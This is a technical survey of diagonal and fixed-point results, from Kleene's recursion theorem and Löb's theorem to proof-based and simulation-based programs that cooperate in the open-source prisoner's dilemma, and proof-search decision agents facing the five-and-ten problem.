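Suppose we number all programs that take a natural number as input, and write run(e, x) for the output of program e on input x. If every program halted with output 0 or 1, run would be a computable table whose rows included every computable function from the natural numbers to {0, 1}. Swapping 0 and 1 along the diagonal would then give a computable function missing from the table, a contradiction. Therefore, no computable table can contain every such function.

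Yet there is a universal machine, a single program that computes run(e, x) for every e and x, much as an interpreter does. It avoids the contradiction because some programs never halt. Let k be the program that, on input n, computes run(n, n) and adds 1. On input k this gives

run(k, k) = run(k, k) + 1.

No number satisfies this equation, but "never halts" does, as it did for the program that simulates itself and reverses the result. In terms of Lawvere's theorem, B consists of the natural numbers and the value "never halts", and adding 1 leaves that value unchanged.

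Even on this larger B, some functions have no fixed point. One of them sends "never halts" to 0 and every number to "never halts". Because it has no fixed point, no program can compute it. But if a program could always tell whether another program halts, we could use it to compute this function. This proves Turing's result that no program solves the halting problem.

### Quines and Kleene's recursion theorem

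A program can obtain its own source code without reading it from a file. The following line of Python prints itself:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The string s is a template for the whole line, with a gap marked %r where s belongs. The expression s % s fills the gap with a quoted copy of s and turns %% into a single %, which gives the complete line. Because the program contains a template and an instruction to fill the template with itself, it doesn't have to contain a full copy of itself, which would in turn have to contain another.

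Programmers call this a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, who used the same device to build a paradox in English. His sentence consists of the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation", preceded by that phrase in quotation marks. If we replace print in both places with another function h, the program computes h of its own source code.

Stephen Kleene proved a general form of this in 1938, now known as his second recursion theorem. Let f(x, y) be any computable function, possibly one that fails to halt on some inputs. Then there is a program e such that, for every y,

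run(e, y) = f(e, y).

So when we write a program, we may assume that it has access to its own source code. The proof uses a computable function S that fixes the first input of a two-input program. For such a program p, S(p, x) is the program that runs p on x and y when given y. Let p be a program that computes f(S(x, x), y) from x and y, and let e = S(p, p). On input y, program e runs p on p and y, which gives f(S(p, p), y) = f(e, y). Here p is the template, and S(p, p) fills it with itself, as s % s does in the quine.

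If f(e, y) = e, the theorem gives a quine. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) uses it to obtain a program that outputs 1 when given its own text and 0 otherwise. Kavvos (2016) shows in *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion* how the theorem provides ordinary recursion. If f(e, y) is 1 when y = 0, and y times run(e, y − 1) otherwise, the resulting program computes factorials.

The theorem also limits what anyone can predict from source code. Suppose a program D could decide, from the source code of any program, whether the function it computes has a certain property. Let a be a program whose function has the property and b one whose function lacks it. By Kleene's theorem, we can write a program that runs D on its own source code, then behaves like b if D answers yes and like a if D answers no. D is wrong about this program, so no such D can exist. This result is Rice's theorem, and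 it holds for every property that some computable functions have and others lack.

Hartley Rogers gave Kleene's theorem a form closer to an ordinary fixed point theorem. If h is a computable function that maps every program to a program, then some program e computes the same function as h(e). The programs e and h(e) need not be the same. For example, if programs are numbered and h(n) = n + 1, then h leaves no program fixed, but the theorem shows that some two consecutive programs compute the same function.

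### The diagonal lemma

The same construction works for sentences of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. PA refers only to numbers, but if we number its formulas, it can describe them indirectly. Let ⌜G⌝ be the number of the formula G. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula α(y) with one free variable, there is a sentence G such that PA proves

G ↔ α(⌜G⌝).

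Let d(n) be the number of the sentence we get by substituting n for the free variable in formula number n. PA can express this simple computation and carry it out for any given n. Let β(v) be the formula α(d(v)), let b be its number, and let G be the sentence β(b). By the definition of d, d(b) is the number of β(b), so d(b) = ⌜G⌝. Since G is α(d(b)) and PA can compute d(b), PA proves that G is equivalent to α(⌜G⌝).

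Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies the lemma to the formula "there is no proof of sentence number y". This gives a sentence G that is equivalent, in PA, to its own unprovability. If PA proved G, that proof could be verified within PA, so PA would also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. So PA does not prove G if PA is consistent. To show that PA does not prove the negation of G either, Higuchi adds the assumption that PA never falsely proves that a number passing some mechanical check exists. If PA had a formula for "sentence number y is false", the lemma would produce the liar paradox, so PA has no formula for truth, as Tarski showed.

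Yanofsky also describes a family of sentences due to Rohit Parikh. For a large number n, the lemma gives a sentence C equivalent to "C has no proof shorter than n symbols". Assume that PA is consistent. If C had such a short proof, PA could check that proof and so refute C as well. So C is true, and all its proofs have at least n symbols. PA can prove C by checking every text shorter than n symbols. But there is a short proof that C is provable. If C had no proof at all, it would be true, and checking all those texts would then prove it.

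### Equal behaviour and access to source code

Kleene's theorem and the diagonal lemma resemble Lawvere's theorem, but they don't follow from it directly. Two programs can have different source code and still give the same output on every input. A transformation of programs is called extensional if it depends only on what the input program computes, and intensional if it may also depend on the source code.

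Lawvere's theorem gives a y with y = t(y), whereas the other two results give a y with y = t(⌜y⌝), where ⌜y⌝ is the code of y. *On the Semantics of Intensionality* (Kavvos, 2016) argues that applying Lawvere's theorem to computable functions gives fixed points only for extensional transformations. This corresponds to Kleene's first recursion theorem, although Kleene's proof also shows that the fixed point is the least one. The second recursion theorem covers intensional transformations too. For example, Kavvos describes a transformation that adds 1 to a program's number if the number is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd. The theorem applies even though this transformation depends on the program's number rather than on what the program computes.

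Kavvos proves a version of Lawvere's theorem that covers these cases. It uses two notions of equality, one for behaviour and a finer one for code, and requires an operation that turns a piece of code into code for that code. If there is also an evaluator that recovers y from ⌜y⌝, every fixed point of the second kind yields one of the first. For truth values, this would give negation a fixed point, so a consistent theory cannot have such an evaluator.

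The distinction also matters for Yanofsky's proof of the diagonal lemma, which applies Lawvere's scheme after treating provably equivalent formulas as a single object. Higuchi explains that this step needs care because equivalent formulas have different numbers. Substituting those numbers into the same formula can give a true sentence for one and a false sentence for the other, so the result is not a function of the merged object. The proof above avoids this problem by working with the numbers directly.

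### Löb's theorem

From here on, φ and ψ are sentences of PA, and □φ is the sentence of PA saying that φ is provable in PA. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to □H. Gödel's sentence is true because it is unprovable, but the definition of H leaves open whether H is true and provable or false and unprovable. Martin Löb answered in 1955 that PA proves H. He derived this from the more general result that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

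The proof uses the diagonal lemma and three facts about provability:

- **P1.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- **P2.** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **P3.** PA proves □φ → □□φ.

P1 holds because a proof is a finite text, which PA can check line by line. P2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can be joined into a proof of ψ by adding one line. P3 holds because the argument for P1 can be carried out inside PA, which proves that checking a proof of φ yields a proof of □φ.

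Now suppose PA proves □φ → φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if sentence number y is provable, then φ" gives a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). PA then proves each of the following:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one half of that equivalence.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from 1 by P1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from 2 by P2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from 3 by P2.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by P3.
6. □ψ → □φ, from 4 and 5.
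7. □ψ → φ, from 6 and the assumption □φ → φ.
8. ψ, from 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. □ψ, from 8 by P1.
10. φ, from 7 and 9.

Henkin's sentence H is defined to be equivalent to □H, so PA proves □H → H and therefore, by Löb's theorem, proves H. FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, cooperates with a copy of itself for the same reason.

Yanofsky presents a similar argument, which he calls Löb's paradox, with truth in place of provability. For any sentence A, let C be a sentence equivalent to C → A. Assuming C gives C → A, and hence A, so C → A holds without the assumption. But C → A is equivalent to C, so C holds, and therefore A does too. The argument would prove every sentence. Yanofsky suspects that the diagonal lemma needs some restriction. PA already has one, because the lemma applies only to formulas of PA, and PA has no formula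 for truth. PA does have a formula for provability, but with that formula the argument only reaches □φ in step 6, and it needs the assumption □φ → φ to get to φ.

PA can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

Call this sentence χ. By Löb's theorem, it is enough for PA to prove □χ → χ. Assume □χ and □(□φ → φ). Applying P3 to the second assumption gives □□(□φ → φ). Applying P2 to □χ and this result gives □□φ. Applying P2 again, to □(□φ → φ) and □□φ, gives □φ, which is the consequent of χ.

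Logicians call this the Gödel–Löb axiom, and it can also be read in terms of programs. Let □A be the type of code that produces a value of type A. The axiom then takes code for a function from □A to A and returns code of type □A. *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom* (2017) points out that this is the type of Kleene's second recursion theorem, which takes a function f of source code and returns a program e that behaves as f(e). *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (Kavvos, 2017) builds a programming language in which Löb's rule gives programs access to their own code.

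Under this reading, □A → A is the type of an interpreter, which runs code and returns its value. Many programming languages have an interpreter for every type, whereas PA proves □φ → φ only for sentences that it already proves. Löb's theorem holds in both settings, so a language with interpreters has a program of every type A. Applying Kleene's construction to the interpreter gives a program that obtains its own source code and runs it. That program never halts, so it never returns a value of type A. This can't happen with a proof, which must be finite.

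### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is the sentence 0 = 1. PA proves that 0 and 1 are different, so in PA the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which expresses the consistency of PA. If PA proved this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. With this choice of φ, the sentence ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem is equivalent to ¬□ψ, which makes it Gödel's sentence from the first incompleteness theorem.

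Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom gives a stronger theory, but P1, P2 and P3 also hold for provability in that theory, so it cannot prove its own consistency either, unless it is inconsistent. An agent that tries to prove that its own reasoning is trustworthy meets the same obstacle.

In a 2007 interview quoted by nLab, Lawvere said that his paper had "demystified" Gödel's incompleteness theorem by deriving it from very simple algebra. nLab also lists the unprovability of PA's consistency (the second incompleteness theorem) among the applications of Lawvere's theorem, but Higuchi says that this result requires further arguments.

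An alternative definition of provability, based on an idea of J. Barkley Rosser's, supports Higuchi. Under this definition, a proof of a sentence counts only if no proof of its negation comes earlier in a list of all possible proofs. If PA is consistent, the same sentences are provable under this definition as under the usual one, and the diagonal lemma applies to both. But PA proves that 0 = 1 is not provable under the new definition, because 0 ≠ 1 has a proof and PA can prove that no proof of 0 = 1 comes before it. P1 still holds for the new definition, so P2 or P3 must fail, which shows that the diagonal sentence alone is not enough for Gödel's second theorem.

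## Programs that cooperate by proving facts about each other

Löb's theorem settles how certain programs play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The table gives typical payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would be better off if both cooperated.

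In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs a "program equilibrium" and showed that players can cooperate in one. His program, which can obtain its own source code by the quine construction, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had described the same program in the 1980s, and researchers now call it CliqueBot.

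CliqueBot compares text, so two copies that differ in a single variable name defect against each other. A list of approved programs would help only with opponents that the designers had foreseen. A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead uses programs that try to prove facts about their opponents.

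### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

Suppose two FairBots meet. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA also proves

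□(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B. Both FairBots therefore find the proofs they are searching for and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

The argument still works if the two programs have different source code. They can be written in different programming languages, and can even search for proofs in different theories, provided that both theories include a common one in which the argument works.

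If we ignore provability, FairBot's rule only requires A and B to have the same truth value, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both solutions. Mutual defection would require both proof searches to fail, but Löb's theorem shows that they succeed.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue against seeing this as decency, because many things fit the description of a CooperateBot. In their deliberately silly example, someone with a cold is in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus, which cooperates by not mutating into a form that would put the patient in hospital. Cooperating in return would mean going out and infecting friends, which few people would do.

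Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates with a program X if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the additional axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

Requiring X to cooperate makes PrudentBot unexploitable, as it does FairBot. The DefectBot test excludes programs that cooperate with everyone. The test uses PA+1 because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that no such proof exists. PA refutes "DefectBot cooperates", so it could prove that sentence only if it were inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent.

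PA can check the PA+1 proof, so PA proves that FairBot passes the DefectBot test. Against FairBot, PrudentBot's rule therefore reduces to FairBot's rule, and the two programs cooperate by the argument above. PrudentBot also passes the test, so it cooperates with copies of itself. It defects against CooperateBot, which fails the test.

A proof-based program needs a test involving a third program to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Suppose a program X bases its move only on what PA can prove about the opponent's move against X, and suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates with X. X's rule therefore treats FairBot and CooperateBot alike, because PA proves that both cooperate with X, so X must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

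### The fixed point theorem of provability logic

Barasz and colleagues treat FairBot and PrudentBot as examples of modal agents. A formula determines a modal agent's move. It combines □ and the usual logical connectives with statements about the opponent's moves against the agent itself and against simpler modal agents, and each of these statements must appear inside a □. FairBot's formula is □p, where p is the statement that the opponent cooperates.

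When two modal agents meet, each one's formula refers to the other's move. Substituting one formula into the other gives an equation p ↔ φ(p). In the 1970s Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved a fixed point theorem for such equations. It belongs to the logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, which contains the general laws of □. If p occurs in φ(p) only inside a □, there is a formula ψ that does not contain p and for which GL proves

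ψ ↔ φ(ψ).

Moreover, any two solutions are provably equivalent. The diagonal lemma also yields a sentence that satisfies the equation, but that sentence refers to itself. The theorem of de Jongh and Sambin removes the self-reference. In the following examples, ⊥ stands for a false sentence such as 0 = 1:

| Equation | Solution | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | any provable sentence | Henkin's question |
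| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | Gödel's unprovable sentence |
| p ↔ (□p → q) | □q → q | the proof of Löb's theorem |

Because the solution is unique, the outcome of a match between modal agents depends only on their formulas. Rewriting a program in another style cannot change the outcome. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, since it defects against a copy of itself whose code is written differently.

We can find the outcome without working out ψ. We can define levels 0, 1, 2, and so on, and count □φ as true at a level exactly when φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □φ is true there, even □⊥, as if PA were inconsistent. At level 1, □⊥ is false but □□⊥ is true, as if PA were consistent but proved its own inconsistency. The real PA has neither of these defects, nor the corresponding ones at higher levels, so the real outcome is the one that holds from some level onwards.

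Such a level always exists because a match involves only finitely many sentences of the form □φ, and each can change only once as we go up, from true to false. If none of them changes from one level to the next, none will change at any higher level.

The next table shows four matches, with the first program's move first:

| Level | FairBot, FairBot | FairBot, DefectBot | FairBot, PrudentBot | PrudentBot, CooperateBot |
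|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| 1 | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| 3 and above | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |

FairBot cooperates at a level if its opponent cooperates at every lower level. Two FairBots therefore cooperate at level 0, which has no lower levels to check, and so they also cooperate at every level above it. Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates only at level 0.

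PrudentBot's DefectBot test skips level 0, because PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot at every other level, so it always passes. CooperateBot fails from level 2 onwards, because level 2 is the first at which the test has a level to check. If the test used PA instead of PA+1, it would include level 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot would then defect against FairBot from level 1 onwards, and FairBot would defect against PrudentBot from level 2 onwards.

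The table also shows which theory can prove each outcome. PA proves what holds at every level, PA+1 proves what holds from level 1 upwards, and PA+2 proves what holds from level 2 upwards. So it takes PA+2 to prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), a workshop version of the work, describes a Haskell program that efficiently computes the moves of any two such agents.

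No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X there is another that cooperates with everyone except X. Restricting the opponents to modal agents does not give a clear winner either. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of slow cooperators called WaitFairBot, each of which has a parameter K and defects at levels 0 to K whatever the opponent does. Because WaitFairBot defects at level 0, FairBot defects from level 1 onwards. If K is large enough, every modal agent that defects against DefectBot also eventually defects against WaitFairBot.

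Other games can lack an equilibrium. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers matching pennies played by modal agents. No matter how one player randomises over modal agents, the other has a reply that wins with probability as close to 1 as desired. Nash's theorem doesn't apply, because there are infinitely many modal agents to choose from.

### Searches that must end

FairBot as defined above searches through all possible proofs, so it never halts when there is no proof to find, as when it plays against DefectBot. A usable version has to stop after checking all proofs of up to k symbols. But Löb's theorem does not limit the length of the proof whose existence it guarantees, so that proof might be longer than k symbols.

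Critch (2016) answered this objection with a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let f be an increasing computable function that grows faster than log k. Suppose the theory proves that, for every k above some threshold,

if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p[k].

Then the theory proves p[k] for every k above some possibly higher threshold. The growth condition leaves room to write the number k, which takes about log k digits. The theory must also handle proofs efficiently. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) uses a version in which the work of expanding and checking a proof is at most proportional to the proof's length.

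Let p[k] be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with its own copy, and let f(k) = k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p[k] is true. The theorem therefore applies, and the two copies cooperate whenever k is large enough. In a series of talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the two copies would do. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% expected the search to reach its limit without finding a proof and the programs to defect.

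Critch and colleagues also study CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Two copies with a large proof-length limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks more generous than FairBot. This happens because a short proof that they defect would make them defect, and the bounded theorem then implies that such a proof exists. With a limit of ten symbols, CUPOD cooperates even with DefectBot, because no relevant proof is that short.

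Searching for a proof by checking strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish almost immediately. This reply is convincing when the programs' designers expected each other. For unfamiliar opponents, Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and tolerance for different implementations.

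Even the outcome of a single match can be hard to determine. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but they could not prove it. Exchanging C and D seems to turn each program into the other, but the proof checker might not treat C and D alike. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the conjecture for a proof system that treats them alike. The system extends PA with two constants for the actions and an axiom that one is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the constants turns any proof into another of the same length. It also swaps FairBot and CUPOD, so the two must make opposite moves against each other. FairBot is unexploitable, so it must be the one that defects.

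Duclaux and colleagues also found an error in an exercise that Critch and colleagues had marked as easy. The program DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The published answer was that DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate, but DIMCID defects. Because CooperateBot never defects, the implication is equivalent to "I defect". A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore cause it to defect, and by Löb's theorem this means that it defects.

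Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to have bounded versions, but PrudentBot presents a difficulty. Its DefectBot test needs a proof that another program's search fails, and a search can fail even when no equally short proof shows that it fails. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself, and cooperate if it finds one. If the theory proves only true statements, no such proof exists. The program therefore defects, but no proof of at most k symbols shows that it does.

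The unbounded PrudentBot avoids this problem by moving to PA+1. A bounded version can only search longer, and how much longer is unclear. Duclaux and colleagues link several unsettled matches to the length of the shortest proof that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this length is at least n^ε for some ε > 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough.

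### Payor's lemma

Critch and colleagues find the proof of Löb's theorem unsatisfying as an explanation of cooperation, because its self-referring sentence ψ is hard to relate to anything the programs do. They asked for a more direct proof. A lemma due to James Payor does without ψ, at the price of a stronger assumption. It states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. In the proof, PA proves each of the following:

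1. x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from 1 by P1 and P2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from 4 by P1.
6. x, from 5 and 3.

The proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor P3, the principle that PA can verify its own proof-checking. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that it cooperates if there is a proof that it will. The lemma's assumption is then that the group cooperates if there is a proof that it is trustworthy.

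This suggests a rule for groups of any size. Each member cooperates if PA proves □x → x, where x is the statement that all members cooperate. Together, the members' rules give line 3, so all of them cooperate. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* estimates the reduction in proof length and complexity at roughly a factor of three.

In PA, Löb's theorem can prove everything the lemma does, since line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem. The lemma also doesn't lead to a new kind of agent. By line 2 and the Gödel–Löb axiom, □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x, so the members could have searched for a proof of x instead. *Is there only one FairBot?* likewise finds that Payor's condition, FairBot and a version of FairBot by Slepnev are all equivalent. The lemma could matter more in settings where Löb's theorem fails. *Payor's Lemma*, a LessWrong wiki page last edited in May 2026, mentions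 a possible version for agents that reason with probabilities, but treats it as still to be worked out.

### Simulation with a chance of stopping

All of these programs need to be able to prove something about their opponents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that this may be difficult or impossible if the opponent is, say, a large neural network. Simpler programs can also be hard to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which analysing the opponent's code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament gave the programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

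In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a way to stop the infinite regress of simulations. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates outright. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that cooperation, so both original programs cooperate with certainty. On average, 1/ε programs run before the chain stops, or 100 if ε is 0.01.

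This is a fixed point of the iterative kind. Let p and q be the two programs' probabilities of cooperating. They satisfy

p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

The right-hand sides multiply every difference by 1 − ε, so by Banach's theorem the only solution is p = q = 1. With ε = 0, every pair with p = q would be a solution, and the programs would never halt.

Mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability q, the grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the payoffs above, the opponent then gets an average of

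1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is below 1/2, this is greatest when q = 1, so the opponent does best by cooperating. The program protects itself slightly less well than the proof-based FairBot, since it still cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. He turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way.

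The grounded FairBot also cooperates with the FairBot that searches for proofs, as Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. To see why, suppose PA proves that the grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate with the proof-based one. Then the proof-based FairBot cooperates, so the grounded one cooperates whether it stops or simulates. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate.

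The method may never halt with three or more players. With three, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more, and if ε is below 1/2, there is a positive probability that this branching never ends. Cooper and colleagues note that a similar problem arises when a program runs the same opponent several times to estimate its probabilities. They generalise Oesterheld's program and show that simulation can support a much wider range of equilibria if all programs can access the same random numbers, which lets them stop at the same depth. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot reach every equilibrium that Tennenholtz's comparison of source code can.

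### When programs see only part of each other

Real programs rarely have complete access to each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model partial access by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move the player chooses. Then reading the opponent's program reveals nothing about its behaviour, and pure equilibria produce the same outcomes as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

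The researchers also ran experiments with a fixed set of eight programs, including FairBot, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot. With full access to source code, some equilibria have both players always cooperating, and in each of these both players choose FairBot with probability at least 1/9. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population they sampled reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium.

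This result depends on the choice of programs and on an assumption about matches that no one has settled. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation. Programs generally cooperated less when they had less information about each other, except in some narrow ranges where information was already scarce.

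## Agents that prove facts about their own choices and successors

FairBot chooses its move by looking for a proof about its opponent. An agent can also look for proofs about itself, and choose an action by proving what would follow from each option. But a deterministic agent will take only one of those options. For every other option, "if I take this action, I get u" has a false premise, so logic counts it as true whatever u is. Soares and Fallenstein call conditionals with logically impossible premises counterpossibles. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, they argue that a decision theory for embedded agents needs counterpossibles, and they consider proof search as one way to make sense of them.

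### Choosing by proof search

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes a simple agent of this kind. The world is a program that calls the agent and returns a payoff. The agent can read the world's source code and its own. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "if the agent takes action a, the payoff is u", then takes the action from the theorem with the highest u.

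Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. One box always holds $1,000. A second box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor has foreseen that the agent will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Here the predictor runs the agent's program. The agent can prove from the world's source code that taking only the second box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes only the second box.

The false premises cause no problems here if the agent's theory is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Suppose the agent could prove that it won't take some action. It could then prove that this action yields any payoff at all, including one higher than every real payoff, so it would take the action. Its theory would then have proved a falsehood, which a sound theory can't do.

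The argument needs a length limit that leaves room for the extra steps. In a later post, Slepnev called the limit a "magic constant" because nothing in the world program determines its value.

### The five-and-ten problem

Without a limit, the agent needs another rule for when to stop searching. It could accept the first payoff it proves for each action, but this rule can fail even in a trivial problem, such as choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill when the payoff is the value of the bill taken. Demski and Garrabrant use this problem in *Embedded Agency* to show how hard it is for an agent to reason about actions it does not take. Benson-Tilsen works through the failure in detail in *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014).

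Write A = 5 for "the agent takes the five" and U = 5 for "the payoff is 5". The agent has an oracle that correctly answers whether PA proves any given sentence. For each action, it asks about the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which the oracle answers yes. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Suppose it first asks whether taking the five yields 5, and whether taking the ten yields 0. PA proves each of the following:

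1. A = 5 → U = 5, from the source code of the world.
2. The agent records 5 for the five, because line 1 is provable and the agent asks about 5 first.
3. □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10), because the agent takes only one bill.
4. □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0), because a conditional follows from the negation of its premise.
5. □(A = 5) → the agent records 0 for the ten, because it asks about 0 first.
6. □(A = 5) → A = 5, from 2 and 5, because 5 is more than 0.
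7. A = 5, from 6 by Löb's theorem.

It follows that PA also proves A = 10 → U = 0. The agent records 0 for the ten and takes the five. It has relied only on true statements, including "If I take the ten, I get nothing", which is true because the agent doesn't take the ten.

In this example the agent takes the five exactly when PA proves that it does, so the statement A = 5 satisfies Henkin's equation p ↔ □p, just as mutual cooperation does when two FairBots play each other.

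Lines 2 and 5 use facts about the order of the agent's questions, and the derivation would fail if PA could not prove them. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous for an agent that chooses by proof.

The agent can also choose badly when another program supplies the proofs. Slepnev (2012) describes such a case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, and credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the general problem. The agent receives a proof as input, and if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Suppose the supplier looks for a proof that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 0. If there is one, the agent receives it and takes the five, which makes both claims true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The agent checks the proof correctly but ends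 up with five dollars less than if it had taken the ten.

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the problem. A commenter on Slepnev's first post imagined a world that pays 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An estimator assigns 99% probability to each of the statements "action 1 yields 1" and "action 2 yields 5". The agent takes action 2, so both statements turn out true, and the estimator would pass a test of its accuracy.

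### Acting against the proof

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that became known as playing chicken with the universe. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds it into the following procedure:

1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that PA proves it yields. If there is none for some action, give up.
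3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Suppose PA proved that taking the ten yields 0. PA also proves that taking the ten yields 10, so it would prove that the agent does not take the ten. The agent would then take the ten in step 1, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, it proves only the real payoffs, and the agent takes the ten. The Löbian derivation now fails at line 6, because a proof of A = 5 would make the agent take the ten.

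If PA is sound, step 1 never takes effect. It is there to stop PA from proving which action the agent won't take. We can still predict the agent's choice by assuming that PA is sound, which PA itself cannot prove. Slepnev shows that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and the same proof works for the prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy.

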